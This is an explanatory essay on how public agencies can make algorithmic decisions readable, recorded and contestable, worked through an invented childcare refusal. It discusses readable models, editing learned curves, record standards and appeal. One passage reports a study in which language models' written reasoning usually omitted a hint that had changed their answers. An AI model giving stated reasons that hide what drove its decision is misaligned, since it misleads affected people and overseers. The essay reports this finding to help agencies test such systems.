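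Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and more expert time, and that many organisations have no staff who know how to build them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

Several readable models may also fit the same data equally well and yet disagree. Chang, Tan and colleagues (*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, 2020) found that different ways of fitting additive models could produce contradictory curves with the same accuracy. They also found that models using only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A curve therefore shows exactly what the model does, but it is weak evidence about the world. Before anyone draws conclusions from a curve,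 the team should fit the model in two or three ways and check whether the curve keeps its shape.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The answer has changed since Rudin wrote. TabArena is a public benchmark that compares methods on 51 tables of real data. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on their own new model, reprint its leaderboard for 99 methods. Four rows show the range:

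| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Average improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The Explainable Boosting Machine is a modern additive model. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and has long been a standard choice for data in tables. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, measures how often one method beats another. XGBoost's lead of 116 points means it should beat the additive model on about two datasets out of three. The last column shows how much the error would fall if the best method for each dataset were used instead, and on this measure the additive model is only about three percentage points behind XGBoost. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the kind of competing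 model she had in mind.

It holds up less well against the newest models. *Tabular foundation models*, which developers train in advance, often on artificial tables, hold the top rows. They take an agency's past cases as examples and predict new ones without further training. The top rating was 1,569 when *TabArena* (2025) published its first leaderboard. Kumo-Tabular's rating of 1,957 implies that it would beat the tuned additive model on nearly every dataset.

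A foundation model is also harder to revise, because it has no curve or rule for the agency to correct. Staff can change the examples or adjust the output, but they cannot easily tell what else will change. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) offers a partial remedy. It replaces the model's last step with a weighted average of the results of past cases, so a reviewer can see which cases counted most in each prediction. On 55 datasets, this version did about as well as existing foundation models. The earlier steps, which determine how similar two cases are, remain opaque.

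An agency cannot use averages across 51 datasets to determine how large the gap is on its own files. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking even among readable methods for yes-or-no predictions, so the agency has to run the comparison itself. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and accepting a complex one only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

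Suppose inspectors can open 1,000 files a year. On last year's files, the readable model would have led them to 400 overpayments and the complex one to 420. Chance could easily move either figure by 15 or more, so a difference of 20 in one year is weak evidence that the complex model is better. If the difference persists, the agency has to decide whether finding 20 more overpayments justifies using a model its staff cannot correct. For a hospital deciding whom to treat, a similar gain might well justify it. Rudin suggests that the law could require sellers of complex models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, and buyers can already ask for this.

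### Editing a learned model

A model can also score well on past cases by learning a dangerous pattern. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The records were probably correct, so this prediction would have passed a test on past cases. Doctors appear to have treated these patients sooner and more intensively, so more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

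The team noticed because asthma had its own term in the model. Wang, Caruana and colleagues later built GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve and lets people redraw it. They used it on a pneumonia model fitted to the records of 14,199 patients. With a doctor's advice, they set the asthma term to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk. They called this edit cautious because the true risk may be above average.

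They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to the level of people about 30 years younger. Very few patients are that old, and the survivors may be unusually healthy. The team raised the end of the curve to match slightly younger patients. Accuracy across 5,000 sample patients fell by only 0.0004, or two patients, but both were among just 28 people affected by the edit. An overall figure can hide a large effect on a small group, so GAM Changer also reports results for the people an edit affects. Most of the 28 were women, because women tend to live longer.

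Whether an edit is right depends on which mistakes are worse. In a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a doctor on the research team removed small dips in children's predicted risk at high temperatures because the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that prostate cancer screening might call for the opposite choice. These examples come from doctors on the research team, and the paper does not measure whether patients did better after the edits.

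Experts can disagree about an edit even when they all understand the curve. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one on the grounds that the model should not punish people for having no debt. A third would not decide without a finance expert. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

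An edited curve is a new policy, so, like a parameter, it needs an owner with authority to approve it. GAM Changer records the date of each edit and the reason for it, and staff can undo any edit. A data scientist could propose the asthma edit, the medical director could approve it, and a later reviewer could find out why the curve no longer fits the data.

### Why deleting an input may not remove its effect

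A team that dislikes the asthma pattern might delete the asthma column and retrain the model. Part of the column's influence can then move to a correlated input, as in the earlier linear score example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients had asthma, and 5% of those with asthma died, compared with 11% of the others. Inhalers appear in the records of 80 patients with asthma and 20 without it.

With both columns available, a model can attribute the whole difference to asthma and none of it to inhalers. Without the asthma column, it can only compare patients who have inhalers with those who do not. Among the 100 patients with inhalers, the expected number of deaths is 80 × 5% + 20 × 11% = 6.2, a rate of 6.2%. Among the other 900, the expected number is 20 × 5% + 880 × 11% = 97.8, a rate of about 10.9%. The retrained model still gives most asthma patients a much lower risk, but it no longer has an asthma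 term for a doctor to notice.

Editing works better here because the team leaves asthma in the model during training and sets its effect to zero afterwards. Training has already assigned the difference in risk to the asthma term, so the inhaler term stays near zero and everyone receives a predicted risk of about 11%. If training had split the effect between the two terms, removing one would leave the other's share. After any edit, the team should therefore compare the average prediction for the affected group with the one it intended. Retraining will also bring the pattern back unless somebody repeats the edit.

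### Whether explanations help people find errors

A caseworker with forty files to finish has much less time to study a model than a doctor who can spend an hour on one curve. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people in a position closer to the caseworker's, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Within each group, half could see the formula and half saw only the result. Every version gave the same prediction for a given apartment, so only the presentation differed.

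In the first experiment, 1,250 participants each judged twelve apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the two bad ones.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, they added a note to some screens pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. In the third, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A benefits agency could copy both measures cheaply by flagging unusual files and asking staff for a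 provisional view before showing them the score. But the participants had no special knowledge of housing, so experienced caseworkers might react differently.

A more recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw a risk score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short written reason, and decided whether the case was risky. The researchers tested eight versions of Shapley values that used different references for a missing input. None led to more accurate decisions than the score alone, but explanations consistently made participants more confident.

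Making reviewers more confident but no more accurate is bad for an agency that relies on staff to catch errors, because confident reviewers have less reason to look again. The study also found that standard technical measures of an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it highlights, did not predict whether people found it clear, so a supplier's high scores on these measures are not evidence that its explanations will help staff. With only 37 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and had little to gain from this finding.

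These experiments are consistent with the asthma case because they tested a different task. Caruana's team was looking for faults in the whole model, and a readable model lets one expert find a fault that affects thousands of people. The participants in the experiments were judging one case at a time, and their main difficulty was noticing that the case was unusual. An agency should probably choose a readable model to help the people who review and revise it, and find out separately what helps caseworkers.

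An agency can test whether explanations help staff judge a system's results by using old files for which it already knows the right answer. It could plant 20 wrong results among 100 files and give explanations to only half the staff. As with overrides, it should count both the planted errors each group catches and the correct results each group rejects.

### Building explanations into the whole process

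The explanations so far concern the model, but people often want to know about something that happened before or after it ran. A credit applicant may need to know which agency supplied a late payment, and a parent may need to know how the council measured the distance to a school. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) therefore start from the explanations people will need and work back to the data the system must keep. They tried the method on two simulated systems, one for credit cards and one for school places.

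In the first phase of Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues' *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (2024), a *legal engineer*, who works between the lawyers and the programmers, collects the requirements. For each explanation, the legal engineer records the law or policy that requires it, who will read it, the minimum it must contain, and an example sentence. One requirement for credit cards was to tell applicants that an automated system had scored them using their application and a credit agency's score.

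The technical phase has four steps. For school places, a requirement might lead to an explanation like this invented one: "We offered the last place at Hill School to a child who lives 1.2 km away, and your home is 1.6 km away."

1. The engineer traces where each fact comes from and who is responsible for it. Here the facts are the two distances, the map that supplied them and the ranking that used them. The system must record all of these for every decision.
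2. The engineer writes a query that starts from one child's result and finds those facts in the record.
3. The engineer turns the model sentence into a template with gaps for the two distances. A second version can say "the applicant's home" for staff who answer the telephone.
4. The engineer sets up a separate program that fills in the templates, and tests it on sample decisions.

In the last phase, the people who will use the explanations check whether they are suitable. Parents might say they need to know whether the council measured distance in a straight line or along footpaths. The council would then also have to record how it measures distance, which is much easier to arrange before the system goes into service.

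The school system needed 12 sentences, and the engineers spent about 3.2 working days on them, or two hours each. The credit system needed 34 sentences at 6.5 hours each, partly because the team was still building the shared software. Huynh and colleagues estimated these times from the dates of changes to their files. The engineers co-wrote the paper, and the figures leave out the time spent collecting the requirements and connecting the program to a real system. A council doing this for the first time would probably need more time.

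Keeping the explanations in a separate program lets staff reword a letter without changing the decision software. However, the explanations may stop matching the decisions. If the council starts to give priority to siblings and nobody updates the template, the letter will still give distance as the reason. Every rule change should therefore include a check of the sentences that mention the rule. A separate program also cannot make an opaque model readable. It can report the model's score and the data it used, but someone still has to explain the score.

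### Language models that apply a written policy

An agency can also give a written policy and a person's file to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and ask it for a decision with reasons. This seems at first to solve both problems, because anyone can read the policy and change a sentence, and the reasons are in plain English.

Editing the policy text is easy, but the agency has to check what the edit does, because the model processes the whole document each time and new wording in one clause may affect how it applies another. Suppose the town that refused Lena childcare help had used a language model, and now changes "twelve months" to "three months" in its policy. Staff rerun 200 old applications and work out by hand that 15 results should change. The model changes 19 results, including only 12 of those 15. It has missed three families and altered seven results that should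 have stayed the same.

Some of those seven may have nothing to do with the edit, since a language model can give different answers to the same file. The town should first run the old policy several times to see how much the results vary. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update can change the results even if the policy stays the same.

A model's stated reasons need a separate test. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, mentioned it in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Much newer models have replaced both and may have different rates, so an agency needs figures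 for the model it uses.

Staff could easily run a similar test by adding a colleague's note to each of 100 old files, saying that the claim looks doubtful. If 20 decisions change to refusals and only five of the explanations mention the note, 15 people would have received explanations that left out what changed the decision. They might spend months disputing a point that didn't affect the result.

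Giving the language model a smaller job can reduce the problem. It could find the income figures in Lena's documents and mark the passages they came from, while ordinary code calculates the average and compares it with the limit. The code would then fill in a template letter with the recorded figures. Huynh and colleagues chose templates over generative AI for their explanations because a language model can produce false statements. The language model may still misread a payslip, but Lena can check the marked passage against her own copy. A caseworker should still decide questions such as whether her hardship is exceptional.

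## Keeping records that a later reviewer can use

Code and models show a reviewer what a system computes, but not why the invented town averages Lena's income over twelve months or where a caseworker found the figure for her pay in March. Someone has to write these things down at the time. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. One pointed out that when a result depends on choices made early in a project, nobody can simply rerun the work with different ones. The same person expected users to forget the cautions about the data once a model was in service.

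### Four stages of record-keeping

The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues, which divides the life of a system into four stages, borrows from English administrative law. Under that law, courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. For example, an official must consider all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. A court can check much of this from a list of the data that went into a system, even if nobody in court understands the model.

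During *commissioning*, managers record what the system is for, why the organisation needs it and which way of working it will replace. They also keep impact assessments, contracts, acceptance tests and minutes. A reviewer can then check whether the organisation still uses the system for its original purpose. The 2023 data review of Australia's aged-care tool covered little, and outsiders know this only because the released papers included the review's scope.

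*Model building* produces records of where the data came from, how developers filled gaps in it, which methods they tried and discarded, and how the model performed in tests. These records show what the developers assumed, including what they meant by a word like "fair". Critics of one American reoffending score found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the share rated medium or high risk was over twice as large for Black defendants as for white ones. The developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Cobbe and colleagues note that a score cannot in practice satisfy both definitions of fairness, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose.

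In the *decision-making* stage, the organisation records each case's inputs and output, the version of the system, what staff saw on screen, what they did next, and what followed from the decision. It also keeps manuals and training materials, but these show only what staff should have done. One of the Australian interviewees had built a tool around criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored its recommendations and used other criteria, so a reviewer who had only the manual would have misunderstood how the decisions were made.

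*Investigation* covers audits and the release of information. The organisation records who examined the system, what they found, what it changed as a result, and which documents it gave to whom. The next reviewer can then check whether anyone fixed a known fault.

Cobbe and colleagues do not prescribe forms for any of this. Their list mainly guards against what they call *unwitting opacity*, when people fail to record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it.

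### Reasons, descriptions and case records

Reviewers want to know why somebody made a choice, how the system works now, and what happened to a particular person. An agency should keep a separate record for each question because each record has to be maintained differently. When the agency changes its mind, it should add the new reason and leave the old one as it was written. It has to update the description of the system with every release. It should change the record of a past case only by adding a dated correction.

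For reasons, software teams often use *architecture decision records*, short documents that set out the context of one decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences. When a team reverses a decision, it marks the old document as superseded and keeps it. Older forms of design-rationale log, which *Record Sufficiency* summarises, also list the rejected options and the arguments for and against each. The town could have written this entry about its averaging period:

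> The council approved Decision 14 in March 2019. We average income over twelve months. We rejected a three-month average because hotel staff earn most of their money in summer and would qualify every winter, even with a yearly income well above the limit. The drawback is that parents who lose their jobs may wait months for help. We should reconsider the decision if hotel staff fall below a tenth of applicants.

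If the hotels have since closed, a councillor who reads this entry can see that the main reason for the rule has gone. If they are still open, the councillor knows which families to look at before shortening the period. Without the entry, the council might keep a pointless rule out of caution, or change it and run into the hotel problem again the following winter.

Two common documents describe the current state of a learned system. A *datasheet* gives a dataset's original purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, suitable uses, and maintainer. A *model card* lists a model's version, intended uses, training data, test results for different groups, and known weaknesses. For a system whose rules were written by people, the agency can record much of the same information in a dated table of parameters and a list of rule versions.

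A model card describes a model at one moment, but a system can change its own surroundings, for example when a risk score determines which files inspectors open. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) introduces a document for systems that people keep retraining or adjusting. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, and a Reward Report starts from what counts as a good result. It has six sections: basic details, the aim, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, the tests, and maintenance.

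The maintenance section sets a timetable for updating the report, lists events that require an earlier update, and logs changes. For a benefit-inspection score, the agency might promise a yearly update, and an earlier one if more than 70% of inspections of single parents found nothing wrong. If it later raised the target from €600 to €750 because of inflation, it would log the change, the reason, and what it had learned under the old target.

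Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. The report covers questions that a model card would usually miss, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. The samples show that the form can describe very different systems, but they don't show that a busy team will still be filling it in after five years, which is what an agency would most want to know.

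### What a single decision record must preserve

Amadeus Brandes, an independent researcher, proposes a standard for the record of one decision in *Record Sufficiency*. A reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. The record must also be true. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions:

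1. What did somebody claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the answer not already settled?
3. What material did the decision-maker consider?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat?
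10. Where can people challenge it, and on what grounds?

Brandes's proposal is narrower than reviewability. It calls for one document that makes a single decision understandable. The decision-maker should write it when issuing the decision, because readers cannot distinguish reasons written later from excuses. Cobbe and colleagues offer a method for choosing what to record across a whole process, and a reviewer may have to gather material from several stages. An agency needs this wider framework too, because even perfect records of individual decisions would not show whether it trained its model on suitable data.

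Brandes tests the idea on three invented cases. In one, people labelling a dataset disagree about whether an item is a medical device, and a reviewer accepts the medical device label under the project's policy. In another, a campaign team asks to use a photograph on its website and in paid social media, but the licence covers only the website, so the reviewer releases it with restrictions. In the third, a clinical trial's main outcome changes in the public registry after enrolment has begun, and a fixed rule classes the change as "material".

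Readers can easily read too much into the words "accepted", "released" and "material". The label does not make the product a medical device in law, the release does not cover advertisements, and a material change is not proof of misconduct. The seventh question is meant to prevent these misreadings. When one public office passes a file to another, the recipient can likewise read too much into "refused" or "high risk".

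Brandes then altered two of the records. In the labelling case, he rewrote a disagreement as a unanimous vote, and the false record passed all four of his automatic checks. Someone could discover the lie only by comparing it with a record the reviewer had not written, such as the labelling software's log. In the trial case, he truthfully recorded that the system had mistakenly applied the rule to a change made before the trial started. This record also passed the checks, but a reader could find the error by comparing the dates with the rule. The cases show what the format can express, but Brandes did not test whether it helps readers understand or challenge decisions.

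### Lena's refusal, field by field

Suppose the town sends Lena this notice on 16 May:

> We have refused your application of 6 May for help with childcare costs. Your income averaged £2,050 a month from May last year to April this year, and the limit is £1,800. You would have qualified on a three-month average. If you think we have made a mistake, you can ask the childcare office for a review by 13 June.

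The town's internal record holds more. The last column shows what a later reviewer could not find out if that field were missing.

| Field | Entry | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Childcare help from 1 June | What did the town refuse? |
| Rule version | Income rule 3, twelve-month average; reasons in decision 14 | Which calculation did the program perform, and why that one? |
| Parameter values | Limit of £1,800 | Was she over the limit at the time? |
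| Inputs | £2,400 a month for May to February, £600 for March, nothing for April | Is any figure wrong? |
| Result | Average of £2,050; refused | Did the program calculate correctly? |
| Human steps | 13 May: R. Shah telephoned about a missing payslip and entered £600 for March. 15 May: R. Shah considered exceptional hardship and found none, because savings cover three months of fees | Did a person consider hardship, and on what grounds? |
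| Limits | This application only; no finding about her honesty | Can another office hold the refusal against her? |
| Time of writing | 16 May, 10.40 | Did staff write these reasons before or after she complained? |
| Route of challenge | Review by the childcare office, then an independent panel; grounds are a wrong figure, a wrong rule or hardship | Who hears an objection, and what may it concern? |

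Suppose Lena asks for a review in time, but the panel does not hear her case until November, after the council raised the limit to £2,100 in September. If the record lacks the old limit, the panel may compare her £2,050 with the new limit and conclude that the refusal was a mistake. The record can link to a dated table of parameters instead of stating the limit, as long as the town keeps that table.

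Without a record of the inputs, the panel could confirm that £2,050 is more than £1,800 but could not tell whether the average included a mistyped payslip. Without a record of the human steps, it would not know that the £600 came from a telephone call, and might accept the figure without asking for the payslip. The town also could not show that anybody had considered hardship. The panel might have to start again after Lena's savings had run out, with no way to tell what the caseworker knew in May.

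Lena is most likely to ask why the town uses twelve months. Even the complete record doesn't include the reason, so the panel has to follow the link to decision 14 to find it. An agency that stores its reasons and its cases separately, with no rule version to connect them, will have trouble answering her question.

### What organisations keep

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The most common purpose, which 74% mentioned, was to monitor or improve performance. Logs that engineers collect for this purpose may show that a program ran slowly on Tuesday but not why it was designed to average twelve months of data. Almost half of the organisations also kept some records by hand, most often about the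 system's design and changes to it, so these records depend on someone finding time to write them.

Only 16% of respondents reported finding faults, such as missing details, in their records. The true figure may be higher, because people often notice a gap only when they need the missing fact. The respondents came from a paid survey site, and most had five years' experience or less.

Public models often have little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, had a model card, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. Of the 100 cards examined in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% described the model's structure and how its developers measured performance, but only about 60% listed unsuitable uses and about 20% discussed interpretability. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports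 that 80% of 500 manually checked cards gave no insight into the training process.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports on 97,940 inventories of models' components, generated automatically from what developers had published. On average, the inventories covered 19.5% of the model-card fields.

Many models on the site are experiments that nobody uses to make decisions about people, so these figures do not show how well a benefits agency documents its own models. They also measure whether information is present, not whether it is current. A complete card for last year's model may mislead a reviewer more than a short card for the current one. An agency can quickly check whether a card is current by comparing its version number with that of the model in service.

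### Public registers and the Australian review

A case record does not help people who do not know that the system exists. A *public algorithm register* lists the systems an authority uses, usually with their purpose, data and a contact person. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. But readers cannot tell from a register alone whether any systems are missing, so an outside reviewer needs another source to compare it with.

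The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found such a source in legislation. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identifies 64 statutes that let 23 agencies use computer programs to make decisions. In October 2025, its staff searched the agencies' websites as a member of the public might:

| What the agency published | Agencies |
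|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A mention of automated decision-making, without confirming that it uses it | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |
| A policy or guidelines on automated decision-making | 0 |

The four agencies that disclosed their use are among the 23 without a published policy. One other agency mentioned a policy, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website. The reviewers did not ask agencies what they used, and an agency with the power to automate may not have done so. Some of the ten agencies that said nothing about their use may have had nothing to disclose.

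At least one agency probably did use automated decision-making. It had publicly stated that it did not use AI to make decisions without human oversight, but other official documents showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both could be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. A register limited to AI would leave out most of the programs that calculate benefits and taxes, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner recommends that agencies list simple calculators as well.

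Announcing that a system exists is evidently much easier than publishing enough for an outsider to check it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was one of the four agencies that passed the basic test, with a web page that gave some general information and brief examples. A year later, the Ombudsman still criticised its aged-care tool as opaque.

A public database of individual decisions can be just as uninformative. When online platforms in the European Union restrict a post or an account, they submit a statement of reasons to a public database. By November 2026, it listed more than 4.7 billion statements. Brandes examined 25, each from a different platform. In 18, the free text did not explain why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for facts. None of the statements described how to challenge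 the decision, but the public form has no field for this, and the law requires platforms to send that information directly to the user. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the exact count is less reliable than the general pattern.

### Cost, privacy and documents written for show

Staff have reason to resent record-keeping that takes time from their cases. When the OAIC proposed guidelines that would make agencies publish more about automated decisions, the Department of Education accepted the need for transparency but asked that the extra administrative work be "appropriate and well-targeted".

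Most of the fields in Lena's record take little work, because the program can save the rule version, parameters, inputs and result automatically. The written notes take much more staff time. If the town handles 3,000 applications a year and each note takes five minutes, notes on every case would take 250 hours. Notes on only the 400 cases where somebody has to judge hardship would take about 33 hours. Brandes would support limiting notes to those cases, since an ordinary log is enough where a fixed rule decides the case.

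Keeping everything can also cause problems. Cobbe and colleagues warn that reviewers may not be able to find what matters in a mass of logs, and that detailed records can harm people if they leak or attract police interest. The town should therefore restrict who can open Lena's payslips and log each time someone does. It can keep decision 14 for as long as the rule affects anyone, because the entry contains nothing about individuals.

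It is harder to decide how long to keep the payslips. Deleting them when the appeal period ends protects her privacy, but if a court finds the rule unlawful six years later, the town will not be able to recalculate what it owes her. It could keep the twelve monthly totals for longer and delete the payslips, which also show her employer and her tax code.

Records can also change how people behave. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the change was positive. But 23 said staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large numbers of entries to meet their targets before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A system that keeps every earlier version of an entry would expose this, provided the people with targets cannot delete the history.

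Documents written for show are harder to catch because they may contain nothing false. Brandes found the problem in five example records he had made earlier from a template, which gave the same procedure for challenging a disputed label as for challenging the approval of a piece of software. An agency can look for this by counting repeated text. If 190 of 200 hardship notes contain the same sentence, staff are probably pasting it in.

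The best test of the records is to give ten old ones to someone from another office and ask her to recalculate each result, explain it, and say where the person affected could have appealed. She should also compare a few entries with sources the caseworker did not write, such as the telephone log. This might take a day or two a year. If she can repeat all the calculations but cannot tell why one family counted as a hardship case and another did not, the town's staff need to write fuller notes on hardship decisions.

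## Turning individual challenges into changes to the system

The independent panel that hears Lena's appeal can correct a mistyped payslip or decide that her hardship is exceptional, but only the council can shorten the averaging period. If her real objection is that twelve months is too long for someone who has just lost a job, the panel will find that the town followed its own rule and reject the appeal. She may still be right about the rule, but unless somebody passes her objection to the council, the next parent who loses a job will get the same letter.

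Research and law on challenging automated decisions mostly concern single cases like Lena's. They help settle what she can ask for and what evidence should count, but an agency that wants to find faults in its rules has to do more with the complaints it receives than decide each one.

### Recourse and contest

Seeking *recourse* means accepting that a decision was right and changing one's situation to get a different one next time, while *contesting* a decision means arguing that it was wrong when the organisation made it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain the difference using a lender that wants to know whether an applicant would repay. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably have defaulted, and wants advice that will change both her finances and the decision. An applicant who contests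 the refusal believes she would have repaid, and wants the lender to correct its mistake.

The town could offer Lena recourse by sending her a letter that tells her to apply again in July. If she still has no income, her twelve-month average will have fallen to £1,650 by then, under the £1,800 limit. This advice would be accurate and useful, but she would have to pay for childcare in the meantime, and the town would be treating the averaging period as if nobody could question it.

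Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestation also differ in the interests of the parties. Recourse assumes cooperation, since both sides are happy for the applicant to improve her finances. When she contests a decision, the organisation may lose trust or face a legal claim if she finds an error, so it has less reason to volunteer the information she needs. They define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, which can mean a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure.

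How much evidence a person needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering standard*, enough evidence to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, enough to reverse the decision. An agency should publish both. If it demands proof of an error before it will review a decision, it will turn away many people with good cases, because the agency holds most of the evidence.

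### Why an explanation may not be enough

Organisations often explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a change that would have led to approval, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that this can prove little. They trained a decision tree on 800 records from a German credit dataset and found an applicant whom it rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower, so the explanation exposes a fault in the model. It doesn't show that the rejection was wrong, because the model's mistake may be that it would approve the larger loan.

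Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is over 50%. One applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender rejects her. An almost identical applicant has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and the lender approves him. She can fairly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but by its own standard the lender should have rejected them both.

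Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common kinds of explanation. Even when a person is right about how the model should behave, an explanation that conflicts with their intuition shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near their case, as nearly every model does. The credit example is extreme because the researchers let the tree overfit and then chose the most striking case among the rejected applicants. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The proofs do not depend on the example, but the example does not show how often a real applicant would encounter such a conflict.

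Huang and Grote are a little more optimistic, partly because they ask only whether an explanation could trigger a review. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" would clearly be enough, but it is hard to get the company to say it. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and a company that chooses which to disclose can tell the applicant that another year's experience would have got him an interview. He also may not know which counterfactuals to ask about. A model might treat a candidate no differently if only her race or only her sex were changed, and yet offer her an interview if both were. With two yes-or-no characteristics, there are three ways to change one or more of them, and with ten there are 1,023.

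In other cases a counterfactual is the wrong tool. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned her debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would reliably reveal the mistake and cost less.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. They would limit the number because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But caseworkers cost money, and well-off applicants might use what they learn to manipulate their applications. Huang and Grote present the proposal as a pragmatic compromise and do not test it.

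### Evidence that can overturn a decision

A factual error is usually the most convincing reason to reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing people the data used about them and letting them test corrected values. Suppose Lena finds that £400 of her recorded pay in each of ten months was reimbursement for travel, which the scheme does not count. Her average falls from £2,050 to about £1,717, and she qualifies. If she instead finds that the caseworker entered £600 for March when she earned nothing, her average falls only to £2,000 and the refusal stands, though the town should still correct the record.

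People can also supply relevant facts that the system never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions make the best possible use of the available facts, adding more cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But the software has no input for handwritten notes, so a person has to weigh them as evidence. An appeal that only reruns the same program on the same data gives the student no chance to use this evidence.

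Their most unusual proposal concerns models that produce different results for the same person. A developer can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but differ on particular people, for reasons as trivial as the random numbers used in training. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would reject an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever result is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

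Freiesleben and colleagues think that such disagreement can justify reversing a decision. It seems better suited to triggering a review, because it does not show which answer is right, and the chance of error it guarantees can never exceed 50%. Agreement among the models proves little either, because all 100 may have learned from the same faulty records.

An older approach is to compare the decision with a formal specification. Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed that organisations write down in advance the norms their decisions must satisfy, so that a reviewer can check a contested decision against them. Henin and Le Métayer later designed Algocate, an interactive tool that produces arguments for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical statement of the organisation's norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, which few organisations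 could supply. Most attempts to define a term like "exceptional hardship" in formal logic would fail.

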